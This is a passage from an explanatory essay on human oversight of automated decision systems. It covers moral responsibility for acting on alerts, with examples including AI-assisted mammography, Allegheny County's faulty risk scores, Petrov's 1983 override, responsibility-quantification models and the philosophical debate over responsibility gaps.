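MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone. It does show that radiologists with AI can, with much less work, match or beat two radiologists without it, which is a stronger baseline than one unaided person. The German PRAIM study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, though it did not assign the women at random. In Britain's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the main AI arrangement found 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading without recalling more women, and could cut the workload by up to 31%.

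### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began to show them a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflected how likely the county was to later remove a child from home or receive another report about one. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

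The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information about the family. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county disclosed the problem, which gave researchers a rare chance to see what experienced staff do with wrong scores in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

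The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group. They also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and accepted more than half of those with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others.

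Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They declined 43% of the reports that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all reports marked as mandatory. This modest difference is some evidence that they could recognise the errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the allegations and look up the family's records, which often contained the correct information. The staff had also made these decisions for years without a score. It is unknown whether recruits who had always worked with the tool would have done as well, and Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose manual experience gives some reason to doubt it.

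The study shows that people can correct a system's errors, but not that workers using the tool decided better than the tool alone would have. The recalculated score was only a better estimate of risk, and workers had legitimate reasons to depart from it. Nobody investigated the families whose reports the workers declined, so the study doesn't include a full count of the workers' mistakes. The tool's errors may have been unusually easy to catch, because the correct data were in the county's own system. If a tool is wrong because it was trained on biased records, looking up the same records won't reveal the problem.

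### Why some pairs do better than others

The Allegheny workers had information that the tool lacked. The psychologist Paul Meehl described an ideal case for overruling a prediction, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg. The hypothetical caseworker is in a similar position when she phones the landlord, but not when she only rereads the file. Even with extra information, people can imagine exceptions more often than they find real ones.

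Complementarity also requires the person and the system to make different mistakes. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. If the person is wrong whenever the system is, nobody can get more than 90% of cases right by choosing between their answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which answer to choose could get 98% right.

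But the person usually doesn't know which answer to choose. If their errors are independent, the person and the system disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those 26. An operator with no other evidence about who is right should side with the system every time, which brings their joint accuracy back to 90%.

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared an AI system and an emergency physician on chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients. The two made partly different errors, but combining their findings raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a more general limit. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse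 than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. They identify one arrangement that avoids this, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors.

Operators may learn to recognise a system's errors if they find out which decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though that estimate was uncertain and the true difference could be zero.

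No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Feedback doesn't always help, either. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every outcome and still believed the meaningless labels.

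## When a person is morally responsible for acting on a signal

Suppose the caseworker stops the man's payment after an alert, and he turns out to be honest. He can't learn from averages over a thousand cases whether she is to blame for what happened to him. "Who is responsible?" also has several meanings, and people easily confuse them when something has gone wrong.

*Causal responsibility* is a person's contribution to an outcome. *Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a job, such as dealing with the alerts in a queue. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and *liability* is the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm. *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame.

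Accountability, liability and blame often fall on different people. A new team leader may be accountable to the claimant for a decision her predecessor took. The agency may be liable for the arrears owed to him even if everyone there took proper care. A caseworker who was careless may deserve blame even if no court would make her pay.

### What an alert does to the conditions for blame

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have known, or been able to know, that her action might do harm. She must also have been free to act differently.

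A caseworker who stops a payment after an alert still causally contributes to the outcome, because the payment stops only when she stops it. If the system stopped payments automatically unless she released them, she would contribute by not releasing them. Her contribution would be doubtful if the list of stopped claims moved faster than she could read it.

Alerts have more effect on the second condition. After an alert appears, the caseworker can hardly claim that nothing prompted her to look. She has a better excuse if none appeared, especially if the agency told her to rely on the system.

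Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for it. *Culpable ignorance* is not knowing something one should have found out. In an example by the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know he is doing harm, but he should have read the medical journal that warned against it.

Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, points out that the earlier lapse may have been innocent too. The caseworker may have left the file closed because she believed the system had already checked everything. On Rosen's view, she is blameworthy only if at some earlier point she knowingly did less than she should have. In everyday practice, people apply a lower standard for blame and judge her by what a reasonable caseworker would have found out.

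That standard needs a limit, because a person could find out almost anything with enough effort. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Perica Jovchevski, Stefan Buijsman and Mark Neerincx count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise, without unreasonable burden, that it contradicts the system. A record that takes ten seconds to open meets this test, unless the caseworker has 585 alerts and time for only 100.

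Some real cases are hard to judge. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its operators testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so missed an overdose. Anyone who worked with the machine would have learned the same habit, so most of the fault seems to lie with its design.

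American judges who used risk scores in sentencing didn't fully understand how the system calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. They may have had no way to find out, but a judge who knows that she doesn't understand a score can give it less weight.

An alert by itself leaves the caseworker free to act differently, but she may not be free if the screen has no button for releasing a payment or her manager punishes overrides. Even then she may be to blame. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people who couldn't have done otherwise are still responsible if that isn't why they acted. For example, the missing button doesn't excuse a caseworker who would have stopped the payment anyway because she dislikes the claimant.

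### Four decisions about one claim

Assume, as before, that stopping a payment is justified only if the probability of fraud is above 75%. The caseworker might handle the claim in any of these ways:

| Decision | What she finds | Probability of fraud on her evidence | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the payment after checking | The landlord denies knowing the man, and a second independent check points just as strongly to fraud | 82% | He is honest |
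| Stops the payment without checking | Nothing, because she doesn't open the file or telephone | 15.4% | He is honest |
| Overrides the alert and pays | The landlord confirms the tenancy | 3.5% | He is a fraudster |
| Stops the payment because the agency punishes overrides | The landlord confirms the tenancy | 3.5% | He is honest |

The caseworker who checks and still gets it wrong isn't blameworthy. If she stops a hundred payments on evidence this strong, about 18 of the claimants will be honest, and she can't tell which. She still owes the man an explanation and a quick correction, and most people would think less of her if she felt no regret. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of regret *agent-regret*. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that a bystander does not.

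The caseworker who stops the payment without checking is to blame if she had time to check. She didn't know the man was honest, but she could have phoned him. About 85 of every 100 people she treats this way are honest. She is just as careless when the claimant is a fraudster. If her managers told her that alerts are nearly always right, they share the blame.

The caseworker did nothing wrong when she overrode the correct alert, even though it cost the agency money. A landlord's statement can be false, so three or four of every hundred claims she pays on such evidence will be fraudulent. She controls how carefully she checks and whether her decision fits what she finds, but not whether the landlord is lying, so a bad outcome alone doesn't show that she deserves blame.

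The caseworker who gives in to pressure can't plead ignorance, since she has good reason to think the man is honest and stops his rent money anyway. How much the pressure excuses her depends on what she stood to lose. The threat of losing her own job and home would excuse a good deal, but the prospect of an awkward conversation with a manager would not. She might also have recorded her disagreement or asked a supervisor to release the payment. The people who set up the penalty are to blame whether or not she is excused.

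Professionals do face pressure of this kind. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, an American system that informs decisions about prescribing controlled drugs. Physicians who depart from its recommendations risk a reputation as "overprescribers", professional sanctions and even the loss of their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them didn't think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the risk to themselves. The physicians have a stronger excuse than the judges, who seem to have welcomed the protection.

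### Petrov's override

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov had minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alerts.

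Petrov had evidence the system had not used. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system showed five. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches either, though that was weak evidence at first, because missiles take time to rise above the horizon.

Petrov later said he had never been certain the alarm was false, but he didn't need to be. If he wrongly confirmed the attack, his country might have started a nuclear war. If he wrongly dismissed it, he might have delayed the retaliation, but confirming it would not have stopped the missiles. Suppose the first mistake was 99 times as bad as the second. By the formula for the action threshold, he should have confirmed the attack only if he thought it more than 99% likely. Soviet commanders might have weighed the two mistakes differently, but a new system's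 report of five missiles would hardly have justified 99% confidence.

If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have had the same evidence and made the same decision, but the survivors would probably have blamed him. People think that praise and blame should depend only on what a person controls, yet they praise and blame each other for results that depend partly on chance, a problem Williams called *moral luck*.

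One solution is to say that Petrov's decision was equally good whatever the outcome, and that the outcome changes only how people feel about it. That seems right about the decision, and it is how an agency should judge a caseworker's overrides. It is harder to accept about blame in general, because most people would blame a driver who killed a child while texting more than one who texted just as recklessly and hit nobody.

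Luck affects praise as well. Whether Petrov saved the world, as people often say he did, depends on whether his superiors would have launched missiles on his word, which nobody knows. His judgement deserves admiration even if they would have waited. By his own account, they reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log, which is different from blaming him for his decision.

### Measuring the operator's share

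How much an operator contributes to decisions is partly a question of fact. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure that contribution.

They use *entropy*, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *X* is the operator's action and *Y* is the system's output, the operator's share of causal responsibility is

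*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what she will do, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the system's output. Her share is 0 if you can always predict her action from the output, and 1 if the output doesn't help you predict it at all.

Suppose the system raises an alert in half of all cases. The operator acts on 90% of the alerts and does nothing in 90% of the cases without one. She acts in half of all cases, so *H*(*X*) is 1. Once you know the output, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, so her share is 0.47. If she follows the system 99% of the time, her share falls to 0.08.

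A rational operator should follow a better system more closely, so her share of influence on the outcome falls as the system improves. In Douer and Meyer's main example, that share drops below 20% once the system's *d′* is more than double hers. They warn that putting a person in the loop can therefore make her answerable for outcomes she hardly affects.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green light showed them the system's classification. Some students had an easy task and others a hard one, and each used both an accurate light and a less accurate one.

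The theoretical share in the table is what a perfectly rational student would contribute, and the measured share comes from the students' choices. Felt responsibility is their average rating of their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's *d′* | Light's *d′* | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
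| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students judged their contributions fairly well, although their ratings depended more on how good they thought the light was than on what they had actually contributed. They answered questions such as whether they had relied more on the light than on their own ability, but none about blame.

Theory and behaviour differed most when students with the hard task had the accurate light. They overestimated themselves, and their share of causal responsibility was 46% instead of the theoretical 12%. This made their decisions worse, with a *d′* of 2.0 instead of the 2.3 they would have achieved by obeying the light. A larger share of causal responsibility is therefore not always desirable.

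In a second experiment, 30 students doing the hard task used two lights with a *d′* of 2.3, one of which turned red far more readily. The measured share was 43% with the ordinary light (12% in theory) and 85% with the other (73% in theory). The students had good reason to rely less on a capable system when its threshold didn't fit their priorities.

### What the measure misses

If one caseworker studies every file and agrees with the system 99% of the time, and another obeys it 99% of the time without reading anything, both have a share of 0.08, provided alerts are balanced. They differ in what they would do if the system went wrong, which their decisions won't reveal while it is working well. A caseworker who always did the opposite of what the system indicated would have a share of 0, because its output would predict her actions perfectly, while one who ignored it and tossed a coin would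 have a share of 1.

The result also depends on which cases are included. Suppose the caseworker in the invented agency stops 90% of the claims with alerts, and the agency pays all the others. Her share is 0.09 over all 10,000 claims, but 1 over the 585 she sees. Those claims all have alerts, so the system's output can't explain any of the variation in her decisions about them.

A low average also does not excuse the caseworker in a particular case. Even if she obeys 99% of alerts, she could still have telephoned this man's landlord. The measure describes a working arrangement over time, and a low figure is a good reason to ask whether she had any real chance to intervene.

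*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. Occasionally the sensor fails, and the detergent ruins milk still in the tank. But 99.975% of the alerts were correct, and even when the operator doubted an alert, it was 99.8% likely to be right.

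By the paper's figures, washing the tank despite such doubts would cost an average of 11 shekels in ruined milk and detergent, while climbing up to look inside would cost 748 shekels in lost production. A rational operator therefore always obeys the alert, and his share is 0. Yet when the researchers described an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all held him fully responsible.

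Douer and colleagues think this was unfair, though they call the responses anecdotal because they questioned only five people. But the three critics had a point when they complained that the operator hadn't consulted the shift supervisor. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour before the alert, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The calculation compared washing the tank with a 15-minute inspection and left out asking a colleague. If a quick call was possible, the operator's ignorance may have been culpable even though his share was 0.

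*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds a measure of how reasonable a single action was, given what the operator knew. It equals 1 if the operator chose the action with the highest expected value. In the paper's example, the probability that something is present is 72% given only the system's alert, 1% given only the operator's own observation, and 8% given both. The operator dismisses the alert. The alert turns out to be correct, but the operator's decision still scores 1. The caseworker who paid a fraudster after his landlord vouched for him would get the same score.

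This measure accounts well for bad luck, but not for culpable ignorance. It takes the operator's information as given, so an operator who never opened the file can get a perfect score for a sensible decision based on the alert alone. The measure doesn't assess whether she should have opened the file.

### Feeling responsible

How responsible people feel doesn't always match how responsible they are. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty in ten short videos. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. The participants then rated how morally responsible they were.

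Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The single-action group also felt they had known less and had less causal influence. Only this group's decisions were more accurate. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but in their results they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

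Participants with six options felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, although nobody in the experiment could have prevented it. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how many options they saw on the screen, though the ratings may also reflect the nine earlier videos, in which the choices did matter. Nothing real was at stake, and the participants were presumably not experienced drone operators.

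A person's responsibility depends on what she did, what she could have known and what she could have done instead. She can misjudge any of these and so feel more or less responsible than she is. Some students in Skitka's flight simulator felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges, but watching the gauges was still their job. A designer could make an operator feel responsible by adding a second button that does nothing useful, without giving him any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

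### When deferring to a system is a fault

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator who reads the contrary evidence and still follows the system may have committed a moral fault. This isn't negligence in the ordinary sense, because she did look at the evidence. In their example, a radiologist examines a lung nodule that a system has classified as benign, but the nodule has irregular edges and the patient has smoked heavily, both established warning signs. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but sends the patient home because she thinks the system is more reliable than she is.

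If the patient later asks why, the radiologist can only answer that the system is usually right. That is a reason to trust the system in general, but it doesn't explain why she disregarded the signs in front of her. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person in the loop has a duty to justify high-stakes decisions by the reasons that apply to the case. They consider her error more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because it defeats the purpose of having her there. They also think acting against her own judgement in this way undermines her autonomy.

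But patients want the right diagnosis. If the system is right more often than the radiologist when they disagree, she harms patients by insisting on her own view, and she may have a duty to defer. The same applies to the operator who was right 80% of the time and couldn't tell when a 90% accurate system was wrong. A family doctor who overruled a specialist on a hunch couldn't defend herself by saying that the judgement was her own.

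Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't check, or can't check in a reasonable amount of time. The remaining disagreement is about operators who have evidence against the system. Whether they should defer depends on what their evidence adds. A radiologist who overrides the system because of a nodule's irregular edges may be counting them twice if the system has already taken them into account. But if nobody gave the system the patient's smoking history, she has information that it lacks.

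A system's general record of accuracy is also a poor guide to cases unlike the ones in that record. In another of their examples, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but defers to a system that rates him as high risk, even though the officer knows its training data contained too few gig workers. The system's success with salaried applicants gives the officer little reason to trust it about this applicant.

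People can also defer to a system because they wrongly assume that it has better information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains didn't object because they thought the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they themselves lacked.

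Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 cases, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, so switching did slightly more harm than good.

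An operator who defers to an alert despite contrary evidence isn't always at fault, but she usually is if she hasn't asked how much that evidence changes the chance that the alert is right. An operator who has asked this can also justify her decision to the person it affects. If alerts had proved right in nine out of ten similar cases even after a landlord confirmed the tenancy, the caseworker could tell the man so, and he could challenge the figure or explain why his case was different. She can't give him that answer if the agency has never checked how often such alerts are right.

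## The argument that nobody is responsible

A caseworker who stops an honest man's payment after careful checks isn't to blame for the mistake. If the team that built the system and the agency that uses it were careful too, perhaps nobody is to blame. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The manual for an ordinary machine describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who accepts it takes over control and, with it, responsibility. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn from their surroundings, because no manual can list what they will do. In one of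 his examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift's program had changed since it left the factory.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers couldn't predict everything a learning system would do, and he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

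The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The people who develop, deploy and operate a learned system can't foresee or control its particular errors.
3. The system isn't a moral agent, so it can't be to blame.
4. There are no other candidates.
5. So nobody is to blame when such an error does harm.

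Matthias thinks society can't do without these machines and must therefore change its moral practices and laws. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because respect for an enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Both conclusions hold only if somebody ought to answer for the harm. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. No one is responsible and society bears the loss, but people don't find this troubling.

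The argument can still apply to fraud scores, even though many scoring systems stop learning once they are in use. Matthias also points out that people can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. A developer can thoroughly test a system that no longer learns and still not know which honest claimant it will flag next.

### Whether a person in the loop closes the gap

Another of Matthias's cases is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias rejects having an expert check every result, because a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the machine.

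Suppose the clinic instead asks a nurse to approve each result before the patient hears it. She has control because she can refuse, but she can't read the image, so she has no reason to refuse one result rather than another. If a healthy patient is told he has cancer, she isn't to blame for missing the error, because requiring her approval didn't give her any way to spot it.

Matthias's more general claim that people can't supervise a machine with an informational advantage over them is too strong. The caseworker at the invented agency has less information than the system about patterns in past claims, but she can telephone the landlord, and she may well be to blame if she doesn't. Whether a person in the loop closes the responsibility gap depends on whether she can check the signal without relying on the system.

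Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid his problem for a while. He expects armies to abandon this approval, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its overseer. He notes that a version of the problem survives when a person decides. A computer may interpret radar data and show a fighter pilot icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot controls the trigger but may have no time to question the icons.

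Such ignorance may still be culpable. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses Holly Smith's term *benighting act* for an act by which someone culpably worsens their own ability to know. Clinicians who adopt an opaque system lose insight into their diagnoses, while those who refuse it are left with human error and bias. The paper concludes that they will be culpably ignorant of something either way. But it is hard to see how ignorance can be culpable if every option leads to it. A hospital is more clearly at fault if it never tried to find out which option was worse for patients.

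### Foreseeable error rates

The strongest objections concern the second premise. Nobody can foresee a system's particular errors, but a developer or deployer can measure how often it errs. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) say the most obvious reply to Matthias is that such systems are "predictably unpredictable" and that somebody could have decided not to use one.

The invented agency doesn't know which honest claimants will trigger alerts, but it knows roughly how many will. If its director orders staff to stop every payment with an alert, he knowingly stops 495 honest payments for every 90 fraudulent ones. He is *reckless*, meaning he consciously takes an unjustified risk. If he never asked for the figures, he is *negligent*, because he should have asked.

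Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people often blame each other for creating a risk even when no one could predict who would be harmed. For example, they would blame a restaurant for leaving chicken out overnight, even though it couldn't know which customer would fall ill.

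The same objection applies to Sparrow's conclusion. He compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions that the commander doesn't control but is too young to be blamed for them. But most people would blame the commander for sending a child into battle. Likewise, if using an autonomous weapon is wrong, whoever uses it does wrong. Sparrow could answer that this person is to blame for taking the risk, but not for a resulting massacre in the way a soldier who chose the target would be.

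The objection doesn't cover every case, because some risks are worth taking. If the agency had good reason to use the system and did everything reasonable to prevent mistakes, nobody is to blame for the mistakes that remain. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this result. Bridges occasionally collapse even though nobody was careless, and Simpson and Müller think society can tolerate similar failures from machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it.

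Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect even if the public would disagree. They point out that courts have become less willing to let the medical profession set its own standard in negligence cases. This is a good reason to involve other people in setting the standard, but it doesn't make the errors less foreseeable.

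*Mele's Digital Zygote* considers the view that responsibility consists entirely of estimating risk in advance. On that view, no decisive gap in responsibility remains, because people and neural networks both pose risks that somebody can manage. The paper warns that machines might then be treated more leniently than people after harm occurs.

### Dogs, worms and existing practices of blame

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to Vallor and Vierkant, both Tigard and Köhler and colleagues point out that people already hold each other accountable for unpredictable behaviour by creatures that aren't responsible themselves, such as dogs that bite. According to a 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

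The comparison with dogs works well when the owner left the gate open despite knowing that the dog snapped at strangers. If the dog had never bitten anyone and the fence was sound, a court might still make the owner pay, but few people would think he deserved blame. Existing practice handles such a case through liability, which can compensate the victim but doesn't refute the argument that nobody is to blame.

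The remaining cases may become rarer with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Worms were then new enough for people to wonder whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, finds a responsibility gap most plausible when the people who deploy a weapon don't know that it could commit a war crime. Deployers who can read about earlier failures will find it harder to claim ignorance.

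### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody is at fault in the remaining cases but think somebody can still be responsible. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. Vallor and Vierkant read him as suggesting that people can take responsibility after a harm even if they aren't blameworthy in the usual sense. Trystan Goetze similarly argues that designers are so closely tied to the systems they build that they should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even without fault. He calls this tie *moral entanglement*. It resembles the lorry driver's agent-regret, except that Goetze asks designers to act on it.

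Champagne and Tonkens propose, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that someone of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that holding the officer responsible would be unfair, since an officer who volunteers has less reason to complain.

These proposals can do a lot for the wronged claimant, because an agency head who takes responsibility can explain what happened, apologise and see that he gets his arrears. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it, just as confessing doesn't make an innocent prisoner guilty. Vallor and Vierkant object that Kiener's proposal doesn't fully explain why it matters who takes responsibility. The claimant might reasonably care whether that person is the director who chose the system or a press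 officer with no power to change it.

### Whether a machine could be responsible

The third premise also has critics. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites Christian List for the view that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. People blame companies even though companies have no feelings of their own, so Sparrow's point that a machine can't suffer may not be decisive.

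However, a company acts through people who can understand why cheating a customer is wrong and change its rules. A fraud classifier can lower a man's score if someone corrects its data, but it does not understand what losing his rent money means to him. *Instrumental Robots* explains that most philosophers in this debate treat present AI as a minimal agent, able to act by itself to some degree, but not as a moral agent. Vallor and Vierkant think moral agency requires, at a minimum, capacities including moral awareness, understanding and judgement, and they conclude that no existing machine is a moral agent.

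Language models make this harder to judge because they can state moral reasons fluently. *Should Care Robots Answer?* asks whether a robot could be answerable for what it does, and requires, among other things, that the robot's answers be sincere and oriented toward moral standards. A plausible apology from a language model is weak evidence that it meets either condition. Vallor and Vierkant note that chatbots often invent explanations when asked about their mistakes, though people do this too.

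Sparrow doesn't rule out a machine that could really suffer and so could properly be punished, though he doubts that anyone will ever build one. Such a machine would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and armies would lose their main reason for sending machines instead of people.

### Four gaps instead of one

So far "responsible" has meant blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has been too narrow, and distinguish four responsibility gaps. A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain their decisions to each other, and a *public accountability gap* exists when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens. An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system don't know their duties to prevent harm,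 or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

Suppose the invented agency buys its fraud system from a company that keeps the method secret. The director knows how many alerts are false but still orders staff to stop every payment that triggers an alert. In a second version, the agency uses a simple points system that it has tested and published, and it requires two independent checks before staff stop a payment. Both checks point to fraud, but the man is honest.

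| Gap | Secret system, reckless director | Published system, careful staff |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | No gap: the director is to blame | Nobody is to blame |
| Moral accountability | Gap: the caseworker can't tell the man why his score was high | No gap: she can show him the points and the checks |
| Public accountability | Gap: the agency can't explain its method to a court or parliament | No gap: anyone can examine the method |
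| Active responsibility | Gap: the director knew his duty and ignored it | No gap: staff knew their duties and did them |

Matthias's argument implies a problem only in the second version, yet most claimants would much rather deal with the agency in that version. The man there has had bad luck and can find out exactly how it happened. In the first version, he can blame the director if he ever discovers what the director knew, but nobody can tell him why the system picked him out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

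They also argue that these gaps don't require machines that learn, since large bureaucracies produced similar ones long before AI. When an agency automates, caseworkers' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whose work the public rarely sees. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems that failed in ways the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain. Explaining the algorithm wouldn't close every gap either, because an explanation after the event may help the claimant without showing that anyone could have predicted the error.

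### Wanting someone to punish, and not wanting to choose

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a *retribution gap*. People want to see someone punished for a serious harm, but if a machine caused it, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite him for the worry that this desire to punish leads people to look for scapegoats.

The experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* suggest that people readily assign responsibility for a harmful automated decision. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff and its board. In the first experiment, with 260 people, participants rated the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve each decision or could only intervene. Her rating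 changed greatly only when she was out of the loop. A second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system satisfied two conditions for meaningful human control. This affected ratings of the IT staff and the board but made no significant difference to the nurse's rating. People seem to hold the person nearest the decision responsible even when others designed the system badly.

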